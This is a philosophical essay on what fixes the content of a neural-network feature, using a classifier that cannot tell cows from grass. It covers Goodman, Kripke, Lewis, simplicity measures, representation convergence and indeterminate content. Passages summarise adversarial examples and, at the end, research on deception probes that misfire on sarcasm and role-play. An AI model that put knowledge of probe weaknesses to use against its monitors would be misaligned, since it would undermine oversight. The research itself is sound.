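The sceptic accepts her arithmetic but asks what makes it true that she meant plus. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic is challenging the ordinary view that facts about what a speaker meant by a word in the past determine how she should use it in the future. One answer is that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke replied that this describes what she would say, not what she ought to say.

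Goodman assumed that "green" and "grue" have definite meanings and asked which hypothesis the evidence supports. Kripke asked what gives a word or thought one meaning rather than another.

Both questions arise for the cow classifier. Suppose an engineer finds the training photographs labelled 1 and 0, with no explanation. Goodman's question is which label the annotators would give a cow on a beach, and she could settle it by asking them. Kripke's question is whether the feature already represented cows when it fired on the training photographs.

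Kripke's example also applies to networks. Suppose two teams train networks to add, using only numbers below 57. One team intends plus and the other intends quus, but the two functions give the same answers on this data. The equal-gradient result implies that two runs with the same seed end in identical weights, so both networks give the same output for 68 + 57. If that output is 125, only the quus team will call it a mistake.

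A person guessing a rule already has the concepts of cow and grass, so advice about which hypothesis to believe can help her choose between them. Training doesn't give the classifier a list of hypotheses. It changes the weights until the loss is low, and the question is whether anything in the result represents cows at all. Advice about choosing hypotheses can't determine what a feature represents. To answer Kripke's question, simplicity or naturalness would have to be part of what makes a state represent one thing and not another.

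### Entrenchment and evolution

Goodman's own solution was that when two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better *entrenched* word. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue" because people have made many predictions using "green", or words that apply to the same things, and hardly any using "grue". If neither word is better entrenched, he called both hypotheses "nonprojectible", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

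The engineer with the unexplained labels has this kind of tie, because people have long and often used both "cow" and "grass" in predictions. Entrenchment rules out "cow until 2040, and grass from then on", but it doesn't help her choose between "cow" and "grass". Entrenchment is also a fact about human language, which an image classifier doesn't use. Even when it breaks a tie for us, we would need another argument to show that it determines what a feature represents.

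Entrenchment may also seem too accidental to justify anything. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes the philosopher W. V. Quine's reply that evolution shaped our sense of which things are alike. Green things look alike to us because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, so we have some reason to trust the words that come naturally to us.

This reply needs a starting point that evolution can't supply. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) imagine an infinite population of creatures that respond to each whole number from 0 to 18 with a number in the same range. Every possible set of responses is equally common. One number comes up each day, and only the creatures that respond to it with that same number survive. If the first three numbers are 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors respond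 correctly to those three. But when a new number comes up on the fourth day, only 1 in 19 of them survives, the same fraction as on the first day.

For selection to produce creatures that cope with new cases, simple rules, such as "repeat the number", must have been more common than others to begin with. Ebtekar and colleagues think they were in real evolution, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. So evolution may explain why we prefer green to grue, but the explanation relies on an existing bias towards simple rules.

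### Lewis on natural properties

The philosopher David Lewis tried to explain naturalness without relying on anyone's language or history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, he held that every set of actual and possible objects has a corresponding property, so grue is as much a property as green. But he also held that a few properties are perfectly natural and others are natural to a lesser degree, a distinction he discussed at length in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983).

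Lewis used this distinction in his theory of meaning. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that an interpretation of a language has to fit certain facts, but that Lewis came to think fit was not enough. Some interpretations are more "eligible" than others because they assign more natural things to the words. If addition is more natural than quus, this directly answers Kripke's sceptic, because naturalness helps make it true that the speaker meant plus, even if she never thought about numbers above 57.

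Applied to features, the idea would rule out most of the competing readings. Four variables that coincide allow 16,384 readings, and only 4 remain if the idea excludes everything except the variables themselves.

But naturalness doesn't determine which of the few remaining candidates a feature represents. Lewis expected physics to discover the perfectly natural properties, and suggested that any other property is less natural the longer the chain of definitions connecting it to them. Nobody can define "cow" or "grass" in terms of fundamental physics. Even if somebody could, it is hard to see why a feature in an image classifier should represent cows rather than grass just because the definition of "cow" was shorter.

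### Simple in which language?

A more precise version of the idea measures simplicity by *description length*, the number of symbols it takes to state a rule. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example that uses the same numbers as before, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 18. Two rules that fit the observations at 4, 8 and 11 are

*f*(*x*) = *x*

*h*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11).

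The added product is zero at each of the three observed numbers, so the rules differ only on other numbers. For an input of 0, *f* gives 0 and *h* gives 9. We would call *f* simpler, but as with green and grue, the comparison reverses in a different language. If the language has a single symbol for *h*, then *f* needs the long formula, *h*(*x*) − (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11).

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, shows that the trick works for any theory, however absurd. We can introduce a new symbol Ξ for all the theory's assumptions and write the theory as Ξ = 0. Counting assumptions is then pointless, because every theory can be written with only one.

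Scorzato's solution is to compare only the formulations of a theory that preserve what we can measure and how precisely, and to take the complexity of the shortest one as the theory's complexity. Scientists normally report a measurement as a central value with an unbroken range of error around it. We can rewrite any theory as Ξ = 0, but we generally can't measure Ξ that way. Scorzato says the same about grue at the time when its definition switches from green to blue.

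This is a serious reply to Goodman, but Scorzato aims to describe how scientists choose between theories. To apply the reply to a feature, we would have to decide whose measurements count. People can see both cows and grass directly. If the classifier measures anything directly, it is the colour and brightness of pixels, which would favour interpreting the feature as a patch of green over either cow or grass.

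A network's architecture and training procedure are at least an obvious candidate for the language, since they make some rules easier to reach than others. If a share *p* of random seeds leads to a rule, we can give that rule a description length of log₂(1/*p*) bits. For example, if 90% of seeds lead to a rule about colour and 10% to a rule about shape, the colour rule has a description length of about 0.15 bits and the shape rule about 3.3. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that any set of probabilities can become a measure of simplicity in this way, and so conclude that "simplicity" can stand for almost any preference.

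The two-weight classifier shows why this measure is a poor guide to naturalness. When half of the seeds followed cow and half followed grass, specifying either variable took one bit. With weight decay and a larger scale for the cow input, every seed followed cow, so specifying cow took no bits. Cow had become simpler than grass by this measure, although nothing about cows or grass had changed. Similarly, the image networks learned colour more easily than shape, but this gives us no reason to think that colour is the more natural property.

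Using this measure to determine content also creates a problem for the 10% of networks that respond to shape. If a feature represents the variable that is easiest to learn, then the feature in these networks represents colour and is wrong whenever colour and shape conflict, which seems perverse. We could say instead that it represents shape, but we would then be basing its content on what it responds to, not on simplicity.

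### Simplicity from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues measure simplicity relative to the predictor rather than seeking an absolute standard. They start from *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that no computer can carry out exactly. It combines the predictions of every possible computer program and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. They then let the programs consult all the information already available to the predictor, which they call its *information vantage point*. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who knows where to find the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet".

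Their main theorem compares this method with any other predictor. Let *q* be the information available at the start, *p* the other predictor's program and *x* the data to be predicted. If *L* is the total penalty for poor predictions, then

*L*(Solomonoff with *q*) − *L*(*p*) ≤ *I*(*p* : *x* given *q*) + a constant.

The term *I* measures how much *p* helps predict *x* once *q* is known. A rival can therefore do much better only if its program contains information about the data that *q* lacks.

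An example of Donnan's from the history of chemistry shows why a rule's accessibility matters for grue. Before 23 March 1962, xenon had failed to react in every test. Call a sample "inertactive" if it fails to react when tested before that date, or reacts when tested on or after it. All the earlier samples were inertactive, and on that day Neil Bartlett made xenon react, so the grue-like prediction that the next sample would also be inertactive was right. But in 1961, nobody could have picked out that date without information that chemists didn't yet have. A preference for accessible rules explains why it was reasonable not to predict the reaction, even though it happened.

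This is a good answer to Goodman's question about prediction, but it gives no unique answer for cow and grass. An English-speaking engineer has a one-word name for each. The most accessible rule may be about green pixels for an untrained network and about cows for a network with broad pretraining. Which variable the same photographs favour therefore depends on whose standard of simplicity we use. The theorem also limits the errors of a whole predictor, and those errors are the same whether we say that one of its parts represents cows or grass.

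It is also unclear how closely real networks follow the ideal. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that a disproportionately large share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A random search would therefore tend to find these simpler functions. It is not yet known whether this leads to a general preference for short programs, or what it means for ordinary training methods.

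### Properties that people do not recognise

So far the serious candidates have been variables that people have words for. But networks can also rely on properties that we don't notice. An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a network misclassify it. In a well-known case that Buckner describes, researchers changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to see, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

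Researchers at first suspected that networks had memorised accidental details of their own training pictures, so it was surprising that an image designed to fool one network often fooled others into giving the same wrong label. Buckner discusses experiments by Ilyas and colleagues (2019) that suggest a reason. They trained networks only on altered images, many of which looked mislabelled to a person, such as a dog labelled "cat". The networks still did well on new, ordinary photographs. When the researchers instead removed subtle patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. The patterns therefore helped to predict the right label in ordinary photographs.

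If photographs of cows contain such a pattern, it is another candidate for what the feature represents. Human standards of naturalness would exclude it even if it were the only thing the feature responded to. Buckner observes that Quine's appeal to evolution gives us a reason to trust our sense of similarity, but doesn't show that other properties are useless for prediction. A network might predict better using properties that our ancestors never needed to notice.

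Buckner leaves open that some of these patterns are artefacts rather than real properties of the things in the pictures. A lens flare, for example, can help predict where the sun is, but it comes from the camera. The gap between people and networks may also be smaller than the panda example suggests. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone that Buckner discusses, people guessed which labels a network had given to images that seemed meaningless. They did better than chance for most of the images, so they could see some of the resemblance that the network had relied on.

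### Variables on which different learners agree

Perhaps a variable is natural if different learners would all arrive at it. John Wentworth, who gave the example of the horse vector, has developed a mathematical version of this idea with David Lorell. They call such variables *natural latents*. For two observations *X*₁ and *X*₂, a variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

1. **Mediation:** once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
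2. **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from *X*₁ alone, and also from *X*₂ alone.

The bias of a coin comes close to this if *X*₁ is one series of 1,000 flips and *X*₂ is another. Either series is enough to estimate the bias accurately, and once we know the bias, one series doesn't help predict the other.

Suppose another learner uses a variable *M* that satisfies mediation. Given *M*, the two observations are independent, so anything we calculate from *X*₁ is independent of anything we calculate from *X*₂. By redundancy, we can calculate Λ from either observation, so Λ is independent of itself given *M*. This is possible only if Λ has a single value for each value of *M*, which means *M* determines Λ. If both variables satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, so they carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions that allow for small errors.

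This is a reason to expect learners to agree, but it doesn't separate cow from grass. In the training photographs, each of these variables determines the other, so if one is a natural latent, the other is too, and the theorem treats them as the same variable. A feature whose activation varied with the cow's breed might be different, because it would carry information that the grass doesn't. A feature that is either on or off carries no such detail.

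Huh and colleagues made a bolder claim about agreement in 2024, which they called the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. They suggested that as networks become more capable, they converge on one statistical model of reality, even if they learned from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. One way to test this uses 1,001 pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers find the 10 others with the most similar activations in an image network. They do the same for its caption in a language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. By chance, the overlap would average 1%. Huh and colleagues found that it grew as the models became more capable.

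Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that network size had inflated some of the evidence. Their main concern is *global* measures, which compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs and not just the nearest ones. Two unrelated networks score higher on these measures if their layers have more neurons relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report only the best match between any two layers. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to have a high-scoring pair by chance.

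To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings so that each picture went with a random caption, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, the global trend largely disappeared. The networks still placed the same inputs close together, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on these local relationships.

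Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the correction itself can remove a global trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

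### Why agreement does not fix content

Even complete convergence wouldn't tell us whether the feature represents cow or grass. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the Platonic hypothesis as poorly defined, Huh and colleagues describe an ideal model in which the similarity between two events *a* and *b* reflects how much more often they occur together than by chance:

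log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If cow and grass always occur together, then P(cow) = P(grass), and any third thing, such as a fence, occurs as often with cow as with grass. Cow and grass then have the same similarity to everything else, so the ideal model represents them at the same point. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that large networks learn from varied data, which include cows on beaches, but then the variety of the data would separate cow from grass, and the convergence of the networks would not help to separate them.

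Goodman had found a similar difficulty in the work of Rudolf Carnap, who tried to recover qualities such as colours using only facts about which experiences resemble each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with six striped cards. Carnap's method groups together all the cards that share a colour with one another. If one of the cards is entirely green, the method finds a green group. But if green appears only on cards that also have black, every green card already belongs to the black group, and the method never finds green as a separate colour. Goodman called this the "constant companionship" difficulty. Comparing networks by the similarities between their activations runs into the same problem when one variable occurs only alongside another.

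Landau and Keren (2026) argue more generally, in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that agreement between networks doesn't determine content. Similar patterns of activation may show that two networks organise information alike, but they don't explain why a state represents one thing rather than another, or when it is in error. If one network's feature could represent cow or grass, finding the same feature in a hundred other networks doesn't settle which, because each of those features could also represent either. The shared feature may even represent something else, as the networks' shared vulnerability to adversarial examples suggests.

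Landau and Keren see the correction by Gröger and colleagues as a practical example of the disjunction problem, because both involve a correlation that we might mistake for representation. But the comparison is limited. Shuffling the captions breaks the link between each picture and its caption, so we can measure how much similarity arises by chance. Cow and grass remain linked after the shuffle, because every photograph still contains either both or neither.

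## Can a feature have indeterminate content?

None of the facts considered so far shows that the feature represents cows rather than grass without a disputed assumption. If annotators labelled cows but the feature responds to grass, the origin of the labels favours cow and the feature's sensitivity favours grass, while simplicity favours neither. Most philosophers would conclude that we haven't yet found the right theory of content. But the feature may have no single content, in which case a correct theory shouldn't give it one.

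### A set of contents

The philosopher Karl Bergman defends the possibility of indeterminate content in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024). He calls a theory of content indeterminate if some representation meets the theory's conditions for having two or more contents. The set of those contents is the representation's *indeterminacy profile*.

A frog has an internal state that triggers its tongue. When this state led to a meal in the past, it occurred because there was a dark speck, and snapping was worthwhile because the speck was an insect. A simple form of teleosemantics therefore gives the state both "dark speck" and "insect" as contents. It doesn't give the state the content "pellet", because swallowing pellets never helped a frog survive.

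The same reasoning applies to the cow classifier if annotators labelled cows and the feature responds to grass. Cows then explain the labels and grass explains the activation, so the profile includes both, but not tractors. Contrived candidates are harder to exclude, because every past success also fits "an insect before some future date, or a pellet after it", for example. Bergman thinks teleosemanticists can simply assume a distinction between natural and grue-like resemblance, because many other philosophical problems also require one. That distinction would exclude the contrived candidates, but the profile would still include both cow and grass.

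Bergman (2021) had argued earlier, in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, that such limited indeterminacy is harmless. Kripke's sceptic allowed a word's past use to fit any future use, which would make meaning impossible, but an indeterminacy profile excludes most contents. Bergman imagines a talking frog hearing a sentence that could mean either "there is a fly over there" or "there is a small, dark, moving thing over there". The frog could still decide what to do.

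Bergman's main argument for indeterminacy is that philosophers can't agree on what a successful theory should imply about the frog. Those who want content to explain behaviour choose the fly, and those who want it to match what the frog can tell apart choose the speck. Bergman sees no neutral way to rank these aims, and thinks the best explanation of the disagreement is that both sides have identified something real. The disagreement is some evidence for his view, but we would also expect it to last if there were a single answer that was very hard to establish.

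### Two tests of adequacy

Bergman proposes judging indeterminate theories by the same two tests as any other theory of content. *Theoretical adequacy* requires that contents do what we expect of them:

- A content sets a standard that the state can fail to meet.
- It makes sense of the behaviour that the state produces.
- The state carries information about it.

*Extensional adequacy* requires the theory to account for the contents that people actually attribute.

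Indeterminate content seems to set no clear standard for when a feature fires correctly. Bergman replies that each content in the profile sets its own standard, and that together these standards form a "mosaic". Each standard describes one way a new case can resemble the past successes. For example, firing on a cow on a beach is correct by the cow standard and mistaken by the grass standard.

Bergman argues that the full profile does the other two jobs better than any single content. The frog's state is a better sign of specks than of insects, but snapping makes more sense if there is an insect, so mentioning both tells us more than mentioning only one. For this to work, the contents must be compatible, as cow and grass are, because a state can't be a sign both that there is an insect and that there isn't.

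He adds that a theory could score each content on how well it does each job, using measures from Manolo Martínez. One measure is how likely the content is to be true when the state occurs, and the other is how much the animal can expect to gain when it is true. These scores can distinguish speck from insect, because frogs sometimes snap at specks that aren't insects. But in the cow classifier's training photographs, cow and grass are both present whenever the feature fires, and the answer "cow" is always right, so cow and grass tie on both measures.

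The second test favours indeterminacy for simple states like the frog's, because a theory that assigns both contents can explain why observers choose different ones. The test is more demanding for human beliefs, which nearly everyone thinks have definite contents. Bergman answers that many kinds of evidence can produce a belief, and the belief can contribute to many kinds of action. Its content is therefore the condition that makes it useful in all those actions, rather than one trigger or what one action needs to succeed. A feature with many connections might have a more definite content for the same reason, but only if some of those connections distinguish cow from grass.

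In his simple form of teleosemantics, the frog's state also has contents that almost nobody accepts, such as the image on its retina. He leaves open whether to accept these contents or adopt a stricter theory.

### Why it differs from vagueness

Bergman first defended indeterminate content by comparing it to vagueness. "Tall" has no exact minimum height, but we use the word without difficulty, so its indeterminacy seems harmless. By 2024 he had concluded that indeterminate content and vagueness are probably different.

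If the sentence "my mother is tall" had a profile of exact contents, such as "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and "at least 180.1 cm", the profile would need a lowest and a highest cutoff. But there is no exact point at which a cutoff becomes unreasonable, just as there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

Bergman shows that we can't blur the ends of the range by giving the sentence several overlapping profiles. A profile contains every content that the sentence qualifies for. If the sentence qualifies for the contents {*P*, *Q*} and also for {*Q*, *R*}, it qualifies for *P*, *Q* and *R*, so its only profile is {*P*, *Q*, *R*}.

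He prefers an account based on Ruth Millikan's work, in which calling someone tall is useful if the person is close enough to a clear case. Because "close enough" is itself vague, no cutoff clearly qualifies as the content of "tall". In the frog's case, "speck" and "insect" both clearly qualify as the content.

The cow classifier's problem also differs from vagueness. A field with a few tufts may be a borderline case of grass, but an empty meadow clearly contains grass and no cow. We can be certain about everything in the photograph and still not know whether the feature was right to fire. Bergman therefore no longer uses vagueness to show that harmless indeterminacy exists, and relies on the other arguments instead.

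### Several contents, or none apart from our purposes

"Indeterminate" may suggest that the feature lacks something. In his earlier paper, Bergman prefers to say that an indeterminate state has several contents, each useful in a different explanation. A pluralist of this kind can say that "cow" explains why the feature's firing led to correct answers, while "grass" explains which part of the picture made it fire.

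Bergman contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that several descriptions of a person's thoughts can be equally correct and complete, just as 20°C and 68°F each fully describe the same temperature. For Bergman, calling the classifier's feature a cow feature would leave out part of what it represents.

Shea also expects simple systems to have less definite contents and suggests two ways to describe them. The system may carry several closely related contents, or there may be one natural property close to all of them that our words can't pick out exactly. He doubts that there is such a property for "flying insect" and "flying nutritious object". One is even less plausible for cow and grass, which are separate things.

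Connections between the parts of a system can rule out some combinations of contents. Shea discusses a brain system that judges either the colour or the direction of moving dots, depending on the context. One of its states could represent either that most dots are red or that red is the densest colour on the screen. Another could represent either that the reward depends on the colour of most dots or that it depends on the densest colour. Shea argues that only two of the four combinations explain the system's choices well, namely those in which both states concern the same quantity. Such connections help less with the cow classifier, because its later layers could reasonably use grass as a sign of a cow.

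Frances Egan, who raised the case of undetached cow parts, goes further than the pluralists. Her *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* treats the carriers as real but takes a pragmatic view of their content. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* explains that a theory in neuroscience describes structures in the brain and how they causally affect one another, and that talk of what they represent is a "gloss" on that description. Researchers can justify the gloss partly by how well it serves their purposes.

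On this view, one engineer may call the feature a cow feature when explaining why the classifier does well on farms, while another may call it a grass feature when investigating false alarms in empty fields. The two can still agree on everything about the network. Bergman borrows this idea to explain why scientists usually attribute a single content, but he thinks the profile limits which contents they can reasonably choose.

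Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that carriers are indeterminate too, which makes it hard to be a realist about carriers and a pragmatist about contents. Artificial networks have a similar problem, since a sparse autoencoder can merge two of a network's directions into one feature. A pragmatist could reply that any direction we choose has a definite activation on each photograph, but this doesn't show that the direction is a real unit of the network's computation.

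### More than a list of correlations?

If the profile records only that the feature represents cow and grass, it may explain no more than a list of correlations does. Bergman partly answers this objection. Suppose every cow photograph also has a date printed in the corner, which the annotators ignored and the feature doesn't respond to. The date belongs on a list of correlations but not in the profile, because it explains neither the label nor the activation. A list of correlations also sets no standard for when the feature is wrong.

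However, a researcher could describe how the labels and activations arose without using the word "content", and would then have to show what the word adds. In *Content is pragmatic*, a commentary on Shea's book, Egan argues that explanations in cognitive science don't strictly need contents, though contents are a useful aid to thinking. She also argues that Shea's theory arrives at definite contents only by considering what is useful to researchers.

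The other main objection is that an engineer who asks whether the feature was wrong to fire on an empty meadow wants one answer. Philosophers commonly equate correctness with truth, and a claim can't be true in one respect and false in another. Bergman replies that correctness and truth may differ. If one state is associated with several propositions, some of them can be true while others are false. He admits he would then need to explain how we can call a sentence true without saying which proposition we mean. This problem is serious for language but less so for features, since we rarely describe activations as true.

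For the engineer, the larger problem is that if the grass and cow standards count equally, the mosaic gives no basis for preferring one response to another on inputs where they conflict. Suppose a feature should fire when its content is present and stay silent otherwise. On an empty meadow, firing is right by the grass standard and wrong by the cow standard, and silence is the reverse. On a cow on a beach, firing is right by the cow standard and wrong by the grass standard, so the two responses are again tied.

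A pragmatist can reach a single answer by judging the feature by the engineer's purpose. If she wants to find cows, the feature was wrong. But this gives up Steve Petersen's requirement that a state be wrong by its own standard.

### Does the first empty meadow reveal the content?

If the weights are frozen, the researcher only learns how the feature was already set to respond. That may help her identify the feature's content if content depends on what the feature responds to. But showing the network the photograph of the meadow can't give the feature a content it lacked before. Otherwise, if she had two identical copies of the network and showed the photograph to only one, the feature would represent different things in each, even though both copies would respond to the photograph in the same way.

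She may even know the response in advance. If the feature is the earlier mixture of cow and grass with a threshold of 0.5, she can calculate from its weights that it will fire on an empty meadow. The calculation is the same whether the feature's content is cow, which would make the response a mistake, or grass, which would make it correct.

If the network keeps learning, the response can affect what the feature later represents. Bergman imagines a frog that learns not to snap at a speck if it has just heard the pop of a BB gun. If the frog's state represented specks, the frog would now miss some of them, so it would have become worse at representing while getting better at feeding. Bergman finds this strange and concludes that the state represented flies or edible things all along. He also reports Peter Schulte's objection that the content may have changed as the frog learned.

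Schulte's alternative is more convincing for the cow classifier. Suppose two teams each take a copy of the classifier and continue training it on images of empty meadows. One team labels the meadows "no cow", and the feature stops firing on them. The other wants to detect pasture, so it trains the feature to fire on them. If later learning reveals what a feature represented all along, the feature must have had different contents in the two copies while they were still identical. It is simpler to say that the extra training gave each copy's feature a more definite content. The frog's case is different because food already mattered to the frog before it learned about the gun, whereas the classifier's loss had never favoured cow over grass.

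A feature can also acquire a new use while its weights stay the same. A philosophical example is a soft-drink machine built to accept American quarters. A Panamanian coin puts the machine into the same internal state as a quarter, so in the United States the machine accepts the coin by mistake. If the owner moves the machine to Panama to collect these coins, accepting one becomes correct and accepting an American quarter becomes a mistake.

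Similarly, a company might start using the cow classifier to map pasture. If a feature's content depends on its use, the new use may change that content, so the feature's response to the first meadow can't show what it represented before. If content depends on training history, the new use doesn't change it.

### How to report an ambiguous feature

A researcher can describe the cow and grass feature accurately without first choosing a theory of content. Suppose it fires on 180 of 200 photographs of empty meadows and on 30 of 200 photographs of cows on beaches. She can count how many of these responses would be mistakes on each reading of what the feature represents.

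| If the feature represents... | Mistakes on 200 empty meadows | Mistakes on 200 cows on beaches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | 180 | 170 | 350 |
| grass | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| both together | 180 | 30 | 210 |
| either one | 20 | 170 | 190 |

Her report could say that the training photographs leave these four readings open, that the readings differ on cows without grass and grass without cows, and that the feature mostly responds as a grass detector would. It should add that she hasn't tested other candidates, such as the colour green. If she has no conflict inputs, she should say that the feature's response to them is unknown. The grass reading implies that the feature makes the fewest mistakes, but she would need a theory of content to conclude from this that the feature represents grass.

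What she can add depends on the theory she accepts.

| What determines the content | What she can add about firing on the 180 meadows |
|---|---|
| the origin of the labels, here cows | The feature represents cows, so these were mistakes. |
| what the feature responds to, here mostly grass | The feature represents grass, so these were correct. |
| no fact selects one candidate | There is no single answer about whether these were mistakes. |
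| cow and grass are both contents | These were mistakes about cows and correct about grass. |
| the researcher's purpose, here finding cows | For this purpose, we count these as mistakes. |

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend similar care in research that attributes human-like traits such as deception to AI models. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects its behaviour has, and what causes the behaviour. They ask researchers to say which kind a claim rests on, what their definitions exclude and which other explanations they have tested. In the cow example, the counts are evidence of what the feature does. To claim that the feature causes the answer "cow", the researcher would have to change its activation and see whether the answer changes. Even then, she would need a theory of content to say what the feature represents.

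Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes on prompts they considered honest, including sarcasm, requests for "wrong answers only" and actors rehearsing lines. The probes often classified these as deceptive. Those results are errors if the probes are meant to detect an intention to deceive. If they are meant to detect false statements, firing on a deliberately wrong answer is correct. A probe's makers can settle what counts as an error by saying what the probe is for, but nobody made that choice for a feature that formed during training.
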